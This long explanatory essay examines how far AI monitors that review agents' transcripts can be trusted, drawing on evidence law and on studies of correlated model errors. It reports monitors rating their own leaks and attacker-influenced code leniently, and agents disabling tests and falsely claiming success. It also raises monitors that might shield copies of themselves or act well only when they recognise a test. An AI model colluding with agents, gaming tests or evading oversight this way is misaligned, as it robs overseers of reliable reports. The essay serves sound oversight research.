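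Models rated an action more leniently when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, models rating code in a new conversation ranked a working change above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. The leniency raised ratings of broken code more than ratings of working code. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

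Other results in the same study are more reassuring. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when the researchers placed another model's or a person's action in the model's turn. Sharing an agent's weights therefore seems to bias a monitor less than sharing its conversation, and a monitor that reads the transcript afresh should avoid most of this bias. But a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on other models' actions would miss the problem, because it appears mainly when the agent has just taken the action itself.

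Researchers have also studied self-preference, in which a model chooses its own answer over someone else's. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar preference for the output of closely related models. They point out, however, that a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better.

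To rule that out, researchers need a separate standard of quality. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff do regularly and grades the results by the standard it would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers the November 2026 round of this test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

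A monitor can favor an agent built on the same model without being loyal to it. In the October round, the model Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph where an Epoch designer had drawn a simple one. A model that favors cluttered graphs will draw them and rate them highly, whoever drew them. The same could happen in the payment case. If a model treats disabling an awkward test as acceptable, an agent built on it may disable one, and a monitor built on it may not flag it. Hiding the agent's identity from the monitor would not help, because the two would still share standards.

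Some safety researchers have a more serious worry, that models with hidden goals could deliberately protect copies of themselves. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this explains the leniency they measured, but the effect is similar, since the monitor rates an action as safer when it recognises the action as its own.

### Why two witnesses need two sources

The Book of Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses to convict someone of a crime, and medieval courts turned this into the rule that full proof takes two eyewitnesses. The US Constitution still requires two witnesses "to the same overt Act" for a treason conviction, unless the accused confesses in open court. The second witness adds evidence only if she saw the act herself. If she heard about it from the first witness, she repeats any mistakes in that account, and the court still has only one person's observation.

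In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders conspire to accuse her of committing adultery under a tree in her garden. When Daniel questions them separately, one names a mastic tree and the other an oak. Rule 615 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence similarly lets a party have witnesses kept out of the courtroom so that they can't fit their accounts to one another's. An operator should likewise avoid showing a second monitor the first one's conclusion.

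In the English case *R v Whitehead* (1929), Lord Hewart said that a girl could not corroborate herself, because otherwise she could repeat her story 25 times and have 25 corroborations. Running one monitor 25 times on the same transcript has the same weakness. The repeated runs would show whether its verdict varies at random, but they would not reveal a consistent error, such as always classifying a permitted edit as cheating.

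In Swiss forensic psychiatry, the experts who assess a defendant rely on partly separate sources. *Out of their minds?* explains that two experts usually assess the same defendant, and each interviews the defendant for about an hour. Having two interviews protects against one expert misreading the defendant's answers. But both experts may also use information from doctors who treated the defendant before, so an error in a doctor's notes could mislead them both.

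Two AI monitors that read the same transcript are even less independent, because neither conducts its own interview. Suppose the payment company had asked the agent to drop the obsolete test, but the operator's software failed to record the message. The transcript would show the agent disabling a test without permission, and both monitors would wrongly report a violation. A record from elsewhere, such as the company's own copy of its messages or a receipt signed by an outside service, would be a better check than a second monitor.

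### What a second alarm adds

Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of sessions, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 5% of the innocent ones. In 10,000 sessions, 100 are bad and 9,900 are innocent. The table shows how strongly an alarm from one monitor indicates misbehavior, and how this changes when a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm.

| Alarms from | Bad sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Chance that a flagged session is bad |
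|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Two monitors that usually share false alarms | 85.5 | 297 | 22% |

If the errors are independent, both monitors flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the bad sessions but only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the innocent ones. In the last row, both monitors flag 85.5% of the bad sessions and 3% of the innocent ones. Each monitor still has a 5% false-alarm rate, so testing one monitor at a time would not reveal the difference.

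The first alarm multiplies the odds that a session is bad by its likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 18 again. If the monitors share errors, the second alarm's ratio depends on how often the second monitor raises an alarm when the first already has. It does so in 95% of the bad sessions that the first flagged (85.5 / 90) and in 60% of the innocent ones (3 / 5), so the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

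Shared errors also make clean reports from two monitors weaker evidence that a session is fine. One monitor alone misses 10 of the 100 bad sessions. If the operator investigates whenever either monitor raises an alarm, two monitors with independent errors would miss only one, while two with shared errors would miss five or six. The second monitor still helps, but it costs as much to run as an independent one and catches only about half as many of the sessions the first one misses.

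### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families, including Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. The average φ across pairs was 0.391.

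A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly increased the correlation.

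Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, and a model's minority answer may be reasonable. On the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 effective votes. In a second kind of task, choosing the better of two answers to a request, they were equivalent to two. An estimate that treats people as interchangeable puts groups of ten people at roughly four to six effective votes on the sentence questions.

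Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9.

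*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 349 models on one collection of benchmarks and 71 on another. Models that had something in common, such as their developer, made more of the same mistakes, but so did accurate models in general. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. An operator that judges independence by brand name could easily pick such a pair.

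Shared errors make majority votes less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models in the study got six of them wrong. The study also tested whether the models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, but at least one of these tests used only 12 questions, and its result was not statistically significant.

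None of these studies measured monitors reading agents' transcripts, so the correlations between such monitors could be higher or lower. As a rough guide, if two monitors with the error rates in the table had Kohli's average correlation, two alarms would raise the chance of misconduct to 29%. With the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the chance would be 22%, the same as in the table's last row.

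### Three remedies and their costs

An operator could buy its second monitor from another developer. That monitor would not share the agent's weights, and it would be free of some of the commercial pressure on the agent's developer. A hidden goal produced by accident in one company's training would also be less likely to appear in the other company's model. However, the operator may have to send its customers' code to a competitor of the agent's developer, and that competitor might gain from an accusation against the agent. For this reason, the EU's AI Act requires the outside bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to be independent of the provider and its competitors. The operator could keep the transcripts private by running another developer's open model on its own machines, though such a model may be less capable. Kohli's results suggest that the two monitors might still make many of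 the same mistakes.

Using a third-party auditor can reduce the pressure that comes from being paid by the operator, provided that the operator can't easily replace the auditor. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, describes a growing market of accounting firms, small specialists and publicly accredited bodies that check whether companies' AI systems comply with the law. In theory, an auditor with many clients protects its reputation, because it could lose the others if it gave one a false certificate. According to Langenbucher, this can fail if outsiders never learn that an audit was bad, if one large client's fees matter more to the auditor than its reputation, or if being known as accommodating attracts business. The paper recommends accreditation and independence rules for auditors, publication of their testing methods, and a body within the client that resembles an audit committee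 but can also deal with technical findings.

Outside auditing is also expensive and slow. Few customers could afford to spend anything like what METR spent on AI readers to settle a disputed repair. And if the outside auditor reads the transcripts with the same AI model as the operator, it will tend to make the same errors despite being independent of the operator, much like the court's fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case.

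Random assignment stops an operator from choosing a lenient auditor. The best evidence for random assignment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment with 473 factories, reported in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of the factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

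A regulator or a group of customers could draw an AI monitor at random from an approved list and pay for it from a common fund. Someone would have to run the fund, and a randomly chosen monitor might not have been used with the operator's software before, so it might raise more false alarms at first. If every monitor on the list came from one of a few similar models, the random draw would remove favouritism, but the monitors would still share mistakes.

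An operator can measure those shared mistakes by running both monitors on the same innocent sessions. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, about 2 or 3 sessions in 1,000 should set off both. If 30 do, the second alarm adds little evidence, and the operator might do better with a different kind of check. One candidate is the word-counting program that caught false claims of success better than an AI judge, because it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as a language model. Another is comparing the test file with its earlier version.

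## Cross-examination of people and machines

If two monitors make the same mistake, they will give the same wrong report, and the engineer in the payment software case won't be able to detect the mistake by comparing them. A lawyer who thinks a witness is wrong can question her in front of the jury. Most American courts assume that nobody can cross-examine a machine, but several scholars disagree.

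### What questioning can expose

Cross-examination is questioning by the side that did not call the witness. The lawyer may ask leading questions, such as "It was dark, wasn't it?", and jump between topics so that the witness can't recite a prepared story. Welton writes in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (2024) that this questioning helps jurors understand what a witness is saying, whether she is telling the truth, and whether she is correct.

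The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". It is better at exposing lies and carelessness than honest mistakes, because a witness who sincerely remembers the wrong face will keep giving the same answer. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that American law relies too heavily on cross-examination even for eyewitnesses and experts, who can at least answer questions.

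Questioning can also damage a true account. In 2003 the psychologists Zajac and Hayne put cross-examination-style questions to five- and six-year-olds about an event the researchers had staged. Most of the children changed at least part of their story, giving up correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The hearsay rule protects cross-examination by keeping out many statements from people who are not in court to answer questions. If a neighbour told a police officer that she saw the defendant with a knife, the officer generally may not repeat this to the jury to prove that the defendant had one. But the rule has many exceptions. Courts admit routine business records and words blurted out in shock, for example, because lawmakers considered such statements reliable enough. An opponent can also use a party's own statements against it, because the party has no need to cross-examine itself.

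### The analyst behind a laboratory report

In American criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment also gives a defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". This right was meant partly to prevent an old English practice that Roth describes, in which justices of the peace took sworn statements in private and prosecutors later used them in place of live witnesses. The statements looked impressive, and the defendant had no chance to correct mistakes in them.

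Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a defendant's right to confront witnesses has covered "testimonial" statements, broadly those made mainly for use in a prosecution. When the person who made such a statement does not testify at trial, the prosecution may use it only if she is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts who wrote them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a driver's blood-alcohol level was on unpaid leave, so the laboratory sent a colleague to testify. The Court held that the colleague's testimony was not enough. The certificate also stated that the blood sample had arrived with its seal intact, which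 the colleague could not confirm.

Prosecutors then tried having a second expert give an opinion of his own. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes an Arizona drug case in which an analyst named Longoni, who had taken no part in the tests, based his opinion on the notes and report of an absent analyst, Rast. SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona* reports that the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the defendant in June 2024. Rast's notes supported Longoni's opinion only if they were true, so the jury was relying on Rast. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) explains that the Court did not decide whether the notes were testimonial.

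The reasoning in *Smith* is still useful in a commercial dispute, even though the right to confrontation does not apply there. If an engineer tells her manager that the agent cheated after reading only the monitor's report, she is in Longoni's position. Questioning her would reveal nothing about the transcript, because she has not read it.

The right to question an analyst has not always exposed bad work. Annie Dookhan worked at the laboratory involved in *Melendez-Diaz*. She testified in many cases after the ruling, and no defence lawyer uncovered her fraud. Welton doubts that questioning an analyst achieves much when the analyst only certified a test, and thinks the records of the process are often more useful.

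### Why most courts exempt machine output

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a defendant has a right to confront a machine. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sotomayor noted that the prosecution had not relied only on a machine's printout, which suggests that a case resting only on a printout might come out differently. Lower courts have mostly held that defendants have no such right. According to Welton, they give three reasons.

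The evidence rules define a hearsay statement as one made by a person, and courts read "witnesses" in the Sixth Amendment the same way. The wording therefore excludes machine output, but that does not show that the output needs no testing. Courts also consider authentication sufficient to deal with unreliable machines, but its threshold is low, and a genuine printout can come from a faulty machine.

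The third reason is practical. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), a federal appeals court asked "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" and said bringing laboratory equipment to court would help nobody. A Pennsylvania court reasoned similarly about ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. The prosecution used a ShotSpotter report to show that Angelo Weeden had fired a gun twice at a particular time and place. The court said nobody could cross-examine the report's author because a computer had produced it. Yet Weeden's lawyers could have asked for ShotSpotter's error rates or questioned its programmers. Welton cites a Massachusetts police station that found the system worked less than half the time, and reports that ShotSpotter employees routinely changed results at the request of the police.

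### How machines mislead

Roth replaces the four dangers of human testimony with three "black box" dangers.

People can design a machine to give false information. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Machines can also learn to mislead. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. Similarly, a developer could instruct a monitor to ignore embarrassing sessions, or accidentally reward it for silence during training.

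A machine can be *inarticulate*, meaning that people misunderstand its correct output. Roth compares this to a robbery victim who says he is "damn sure" of the culprit and means 80% sure, while the jurors take him to mean 99%. A thermometer beside a cold-air duct measures the air there correctly but misleads anyone who wants the temperature of the room. Wear can also cause misreading, as when a fading display makes an eight look like a six. A monitor's phrase "likely deception" can be misunderstood in the same way unless the operator states what probability it stands for.

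Finally, a machine can make an *analytical error* because its programmers made coding mistakes or chose bad assumptions. A breath-testing machine, for example, has to distinguish alcohol from acetone and then estimate the blood alcohol level using a ratio that some experts say varies from person to person. A machine can also learn a wrong rule from too few examples. Roth imagines a camera system trained on 300 street encounters that classifies any three handshakes in a row as a drug deal. Similarly, if every edited test file in a monitor's training data were a case of cheating, the monitor could learn to treat all such edits as cheating.

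Roth wrote in 2017 that machines do not suffer memory loss. This is less clear for language models, which can overlook something near the beginning of a very long transcript.

### Roth's safeguards

Roth opposes a general ban on risky machine evidence modelled on the hearsay rule. That rule is built around oaths, physical presence and cross-examination, which do not suit machines. Courts also often use machines precisely because human witnesses are worse. And the hearsay rule is already unpopular for excluding useful evidence while allowing exceptions that rest mostly on tradition. Roth instead suggests safeguards at each stage:

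- **Design.** Developers would test software to industry standards, and a public committee could settle contentious assumptions. When an expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110 breath-testing machine, he found 19,500 errors and believed that nine of them could affect a reading.
- **Before trial.** The other side could run the program with its own assumptions and see the program's earlier outputs, much as it may see a witness's earlier statements. It could also inspect the source code, the instructions that programmers write, if it needed them to prepare a reply.
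- **Admission.** A machine's expert conclusions would have to meet the reliability tests for human experts. Judges would ask whether the software carries out its method correctly as well as whether the method is sound.
- **Trial.** The other side could point to inconsistent outputs, or to bias or dishonesty among the people who built the machine. Courts might require a programmer or operator to testify. A system able to answer questions might have to answer them too.
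- **Verdict.** Judges could warn jurors about a machine's weaknesses, or require other evidence before a conviction.

A New York criminal case, *People v. Hillary*, shows why earlier outputs matter. Two programs disagreed about whether the defendant had probably contributed to a DNA sample. Roth reports that the prosecutor had kept looking for a program until she found one that included him. If a rule had required a second program to agree, the case would have ended before trial. However, the evidence on shared errors shows that agreement between two AI monitors may add little support.

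Roth also argues that a machine can be a "witness" against a defendant under the Sixth Amendment. If the state convicts people with secret software, nobody takes responsibility for the accusation and the defendant cannot test it. The sworn statements that the amendment was meant to stop had the same problems. Confronting a machine would then mean having a fair chance to test it, with or without live questioning.

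Roth's later chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, puts more emphasis on testing before trial. A program's code doesn't necessarily change from case to case, so one set of tests can cover many cases. This holds for a breath-testing machine, but less so for an AI monitor. An operator may keep the same model for months while rewriting its instructions, and every transcript is a long new input unlike any in the tests. Good average results therefore leave more doubt about a single finding, and the person it affects has more need to test it herself.

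### Welton's machine-specific rights

Welton assumes that defendants should have a right to confront machines and asks which form of confrontation would help them most. The answer depends on how the machine works.

| Feature of the machine | What usually helps the defence |
|---|---|
| The operator makes judgement calls, or nobody can recreate the input | Questioning the operator |
| The code is very large or tangled | Questioning a programmer, who may know its quirks better than a hired expert |
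| The machine learned its behaviour from data | Error rates, details of the training data, and a chance to run tests |
| Parts wear out | Calibration and maintenance records, and retesting |
| The result depends on many inputs at once | A chance to change the inputs and see what happens |

Source code is most useful for programs whose rules people wrote by hand. It reveals much less about a facial recognition system, which learned its rules from pictures. An AI monitor is even less like a hand-written program, because its code would not show why it called a particular agent dishonest. By Welton's criteria, the engineer should ask for the monitor's error rates and a chance to test it. She should also be able to question whoever wrote its instructions and set its alarm threshold, since those are human judgements.

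Welton's answer to the court in *Moon* is convincing about whether confrontation is possible, but less convincing about cost. Matching the method to the machine is supposed to help poorly funded defence lawyers, but Welton admits that these lawyers may not know how complicated a program is until an expert examines it. One defendant would have had to pay $15,000 for a review of a DNA program's code.

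### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin's article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, whose abstract Solum posted in October 2026, proposes the kind of rule that Roth rejected. Bellin thinks existing law handles most AI evidence well, since experts who rely on AI tools must show that the tools are reliable. He sees a gap when an ordinary witness repeats what a chatbot told her. Hearsay law already governs testimony that repeats what other people said, so Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of these statements, using the framework they now use to decide which hearsay to admit.

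The proposal's default is sensible because it would stop a police officer from simply repeating ChatGPT's opinion in court of who committed the crime. Beyond that, its success would depend on the exceptions, many of which rest on assumptions about people. For example, courts admit what someone blurts out in shock because she had no time to invent it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an AI.

The business records exception could be a bigger problem. It rests partly on the idea that companies need accurate records and that employees make them carefully. An operator's monitor routinely writes thousands of reports, and a court might admit them all unless the other side showed that they were untrustworthy, which would be hard without access to the monitor. Another part of hearsay law would work better. If courts treated the monitor's output as the operator's own statement, a customer could use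 an alarm as evidence against an operator that had ignored it.

Judges can also admit hearsay under a residual exception if it has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Applying that exception to AI would raise much the same questions about testing and error rates as proposed Rule 707. Bellin's approach would therefore change who has to justify the evidence more than it would change what makes it trustworthy.

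### Who gets to see the code

TrueAllele is a commercial program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a particular person. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identified 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

The legal test for expert evidence seems to have made little difference. Courts that asked about general acceptance under *Frye* refused disclosure 12 times and ordered it once. State courts applying *Daubert*, under which judges ask whether anyone can test the method, refused all three times. A federal court applying *Daubert* ordered disclosure in its one case. Courts using mixed or local standards refused in six of the remaining seven cases.

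Two of these cases show the disagreement. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access, relying on published descriptions of TrueAllele's method and on studies that tested the program. These were largely the work of its developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that Perlin had written six of the seven studies before it.

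The defence in *Pickett* had an unusual advantage because another court had already ordered the release of the code for FST, a DNA program based on a similar method. Reviewers found that FST left out some DNA locations that carried little information, which its published method did not mention. Later work showed that this could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence could therefore cite an error that only the code would reveal. Cen and colleagues call the usual position a "Catch-22", because a party needs evidence of a fault to get access but cannot find that evidence without access.

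Courts have reasons to refuse access to TrueAllele's source code. The code is about 170,000 lines long and expensive to review, and its developer treats it as a trade secret. But courts can keep it secret by ordering reviewers not to share it, as they already do in civil cases. The 24 proceedings concern a single product, so the refusal rate may differ for other software.

Cen and colleagues suggest that courts first ask whether one side controls evidence that the other needs, then work out the least access that would let the other side test its claim. The side with the evidence could offer a substitute, as long as it would still reveal any fault. In the payment case, the engineer could do without the monitor's weights if the operator let a neutral expert run the monitor on transcripts she chose.

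### The Post Office and its computers

From the 1980s, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission considered this impractical for large systems, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

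At about the same time, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon often showed that money was missing. Over the next 15 years or so, more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices were wrongly convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted of stealing about £74,000 and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. Without them, her expert could suggest ways the software might have failed but could not show that it had. Her barrister cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution. In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them to the courts.

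In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

The Court of Appeal mainly blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems, but the presumption also contributed, and each fault made the other worse. A defendant needed evidence of a malfunction before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked, and that evidence was in records held by the Post Office or Fujitsu. Defendants in the TrueAllele cases faced the same Catch-22.

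In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law. The ministry suggested treating evidence that software generates differently from material that a device merely records, such as photographs. Under that division, an AI monitor's report would need more scrutiny than a stored message. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known bugs and change record. This would also suit monitors, since an operator usually knows about its monitor's past mistakes long before a customer does.

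### Asking a monitor to explain itself

Roth suggested in 2017 that courts might one day question machines that can answer. Language models can now answer almost any question, so an engineer could ask the monitor why it flagged the agent for lying. The answer might sound convincing without being the real reason for the finding.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

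Another Anthropic study from 2025 compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, then explained its answer using the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying. Inside the model, the researchers found one process that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit.

People can also misreport the reasons for their choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to choose between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right. They praised its quality, and none mentioned its position. A human witness's account of why she believes something is therefore an imperfect standard too.

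Pressing the monitor harder also risks making it abandon correct answers. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, told models that their correct answers seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Laban and colleagues (2023) found that models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when challenged, and became less accurate overall. Newer models may hold firm more often, but an operator would have to measure this for its own monitor.

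Suppose a monitor withdraws 40% of its correct accusations and 60% of its false ones when challenged. It then maintains 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio for a maintained accusation is only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The engineer would learn little from the challenge, and she would lose 40% of the correct accusations if she accepted every withdrawal.

### Testing one finding

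The engineer can learn more by running experiments on the monitor than by asking it to assess itself. Suppose the monitor finds that the agent disabled a test without permission and then misled the company.

A cross-examiner could start by rerunning the monitor 20 times on the same transcript, with the same version and settings. If it produces the accusation 11 times, the original report was close to a coin toss. If it produces the accusation every time, the finding is at least stable.

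She could then change one fact at a time. The table gives invented results for a monitor that is working well.

| Transcript | Runs with an accusation, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| The company asks the agent to drop the obsolete test | 2 |
| The agent's notes claim that it had permission, but the company never gave it | 17 |
| The customer has a different name | 18 |

This monitor responds to real permission, but not to the agent's claim to have it or to an irrelevant detail. If it had still made 17 accusations in the second row, the engineer would know that it was ignoring the most important fact in the case, whatever explanation it gave. With so few runs, a difference as small as that between 18 and 15 could easily be due to chance. The altered transcript also has to make sense, or the monitor may react to a contradiction that the engineer introduced.

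A lawyer can ask an eyewitness whether she would still have recognised the defendant in worse light, but the witness can only guess, and she remembers the previous questions. An engineer can test an AI monitor under different conditions, starting each run from the same state, and see what it does.

The operator could also check the monitor's earlier reports on sessions in which an agent edited a test, to see whether it treated similar edits alike. The operator should hand over every report the monitor produced on the disputed session, including any that cleared the agent. Otherwise the operator could keep running the monitor until it gave the answer the operator wanted, as the prosecutor in *Hillary* did with DNA programs.

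Inspecting the monitor's internals could help explain a strange result. Researchers could run the original transcript and the version with permission, then copy some internal values from one run into the other. If this reversed the verdict, they would have found part of how permission affects it. But this requires access to the model's weights, which many developers keep secret, and the results are harder to interpret than those of a simple rerun.

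Clean reports need the same testing. To check one, the engineer could insert a disabled test and a false claim of success into the transcript and see whether the monitor flags them. She may have to do this on her own initiative, because an operator has strong reason to challenge an accusation against its agent but little reason to challenge a report that clears it.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) is more pessimistic about machine evidence. It accepts that the other side could attack a machine's output with reports, data and experts, but concludes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern". That concern fits many real cases. Misra's lawyers and most of the defendants in the TrueAllele cases could not run experiments on the software, and a defendant who receives only a printout has fewer ways to challenge the evidence than one who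 can question an analyst.

If an operator keeps the AI monitor, its settings and the transcript, an outsider can test a particular finding more directly than a lawyer can test a human memory. The operator may worry that unlimited tests would teach agents' developers how to evade the monitor, but a neutral expert could run the tests and disclose only the results. A customer should therefore get the right to such tests in its contract, before any dispute starts.

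Experiments are weaker against deliberate deception. A monitor that recognised the altered transcripts as a test could behave well for all 80 runs, then go back to protecting the agent. A human witness can also lie consistently, but she knows she could go to prison for it.

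## Oaths, penalties and who answers for a report

Nobody can send an AI monitor to prison for lying, which is a natural reason to distrust its reports. Whether the distrust is justified depends on how much of a witness's honesty comes from the threat of punishment, and on whether something else can replace that threat.

### Promises, punishment and compensation

An oath is a solemn promise to tell the truth. It appeals to the witness's conscience, makes clear that exaggeration is more serious than in ordinary conversation, and exposes her to prosecution. The Congressional Research Service (2024) calls the oath the hallmark of the federal perjury statutes. Under the oldest of them, section 1621, a person commits perjury if she swears to tell the truth and then wilfully states something important that she does not believe. Signing a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" has the same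 effect. The maximum sentence is five years.

Perjury is a narrow crime that excludes honest mistakes, however careless, and true statements that mislead. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account, and a jury convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

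Liability for damages compensates people who relied on a false statement, and it covers carelessness as well as lying. A German notary who carelessly breaches her duties must generally compensate the people she harmed if they cannot recover the loss elsewhere. The law requires her to carry insurance of at least €500,000 per claim. Her policy does not cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the chambers of notaries buy further insurance for that.

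Insurance makes the victim more likely to be paid, but it softens the penalty for the notary. An American notary's bond preserves the penalty but gives the victim less protection. In California, the company that issues the bond can recover from the notary whatever it pays out, but the bond is only $15,000, so the victim of a forged deed may get back just a fraction of the value of the house.

Witnesses in court mostly escape this kind of liability. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that convicted people could not sue police officers for damages under federal civil rights law over their testimony, even if it was perjured. The Court feared that the threat of lawsuits would make witnesses reluctant to testify or lead them to distort their evidence. In England, expert witnesses were immune from suits by their own clients until 2011.

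Notaries can face professional discipline even when no one was harmed and no lie can be proved. In Germany, the supervising authorities can fine a notary for keeping a sloppy register, and in serious cases the notary can lose her office. Reputation can also keep notaries careful without any official being involved, but only if clients hear about mistakes, and most people use a notary too rarely to compare one with another.

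### How often prosecutors charge perjury

American federal prosecutors hardly ever charge perjury. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains case records from the Justice Department, counted two prosecutions and eight convictions under section 1621 between October 2025 and May 2026. It also counted two prosecutions and two convictions by about March under section 1623, which covers false statements in federal courts and before grand juries. TRAC's *Convictions for June 2026* counts 7,536 federal convictions for all crimes in that month.

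These figures leave out state courts, where most American trials take place, and may leave out cases in which perjury was a secondary charge. English prosecutors have been more willing to bring perjury charges. Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, lists 232 perjury prosecutions and 193 convictions in England and Wales in 1995. That is still a small number for a country's courts.

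Perjury is hard to prove because the prosecutor has to show what the witness believed, and section 1621 also has a traditional two-witness requirement. Law Journal Newsletters (2014) notes that busy prosecutors rarely want to work through a complicated civil lawsuit to find out who lied. They more often charge people who lie to federal investigators or a grand jury, since the prosecutor is there when it happens. TRAC counted 218 prosecutions by March under section 1001, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, with or without an oath.

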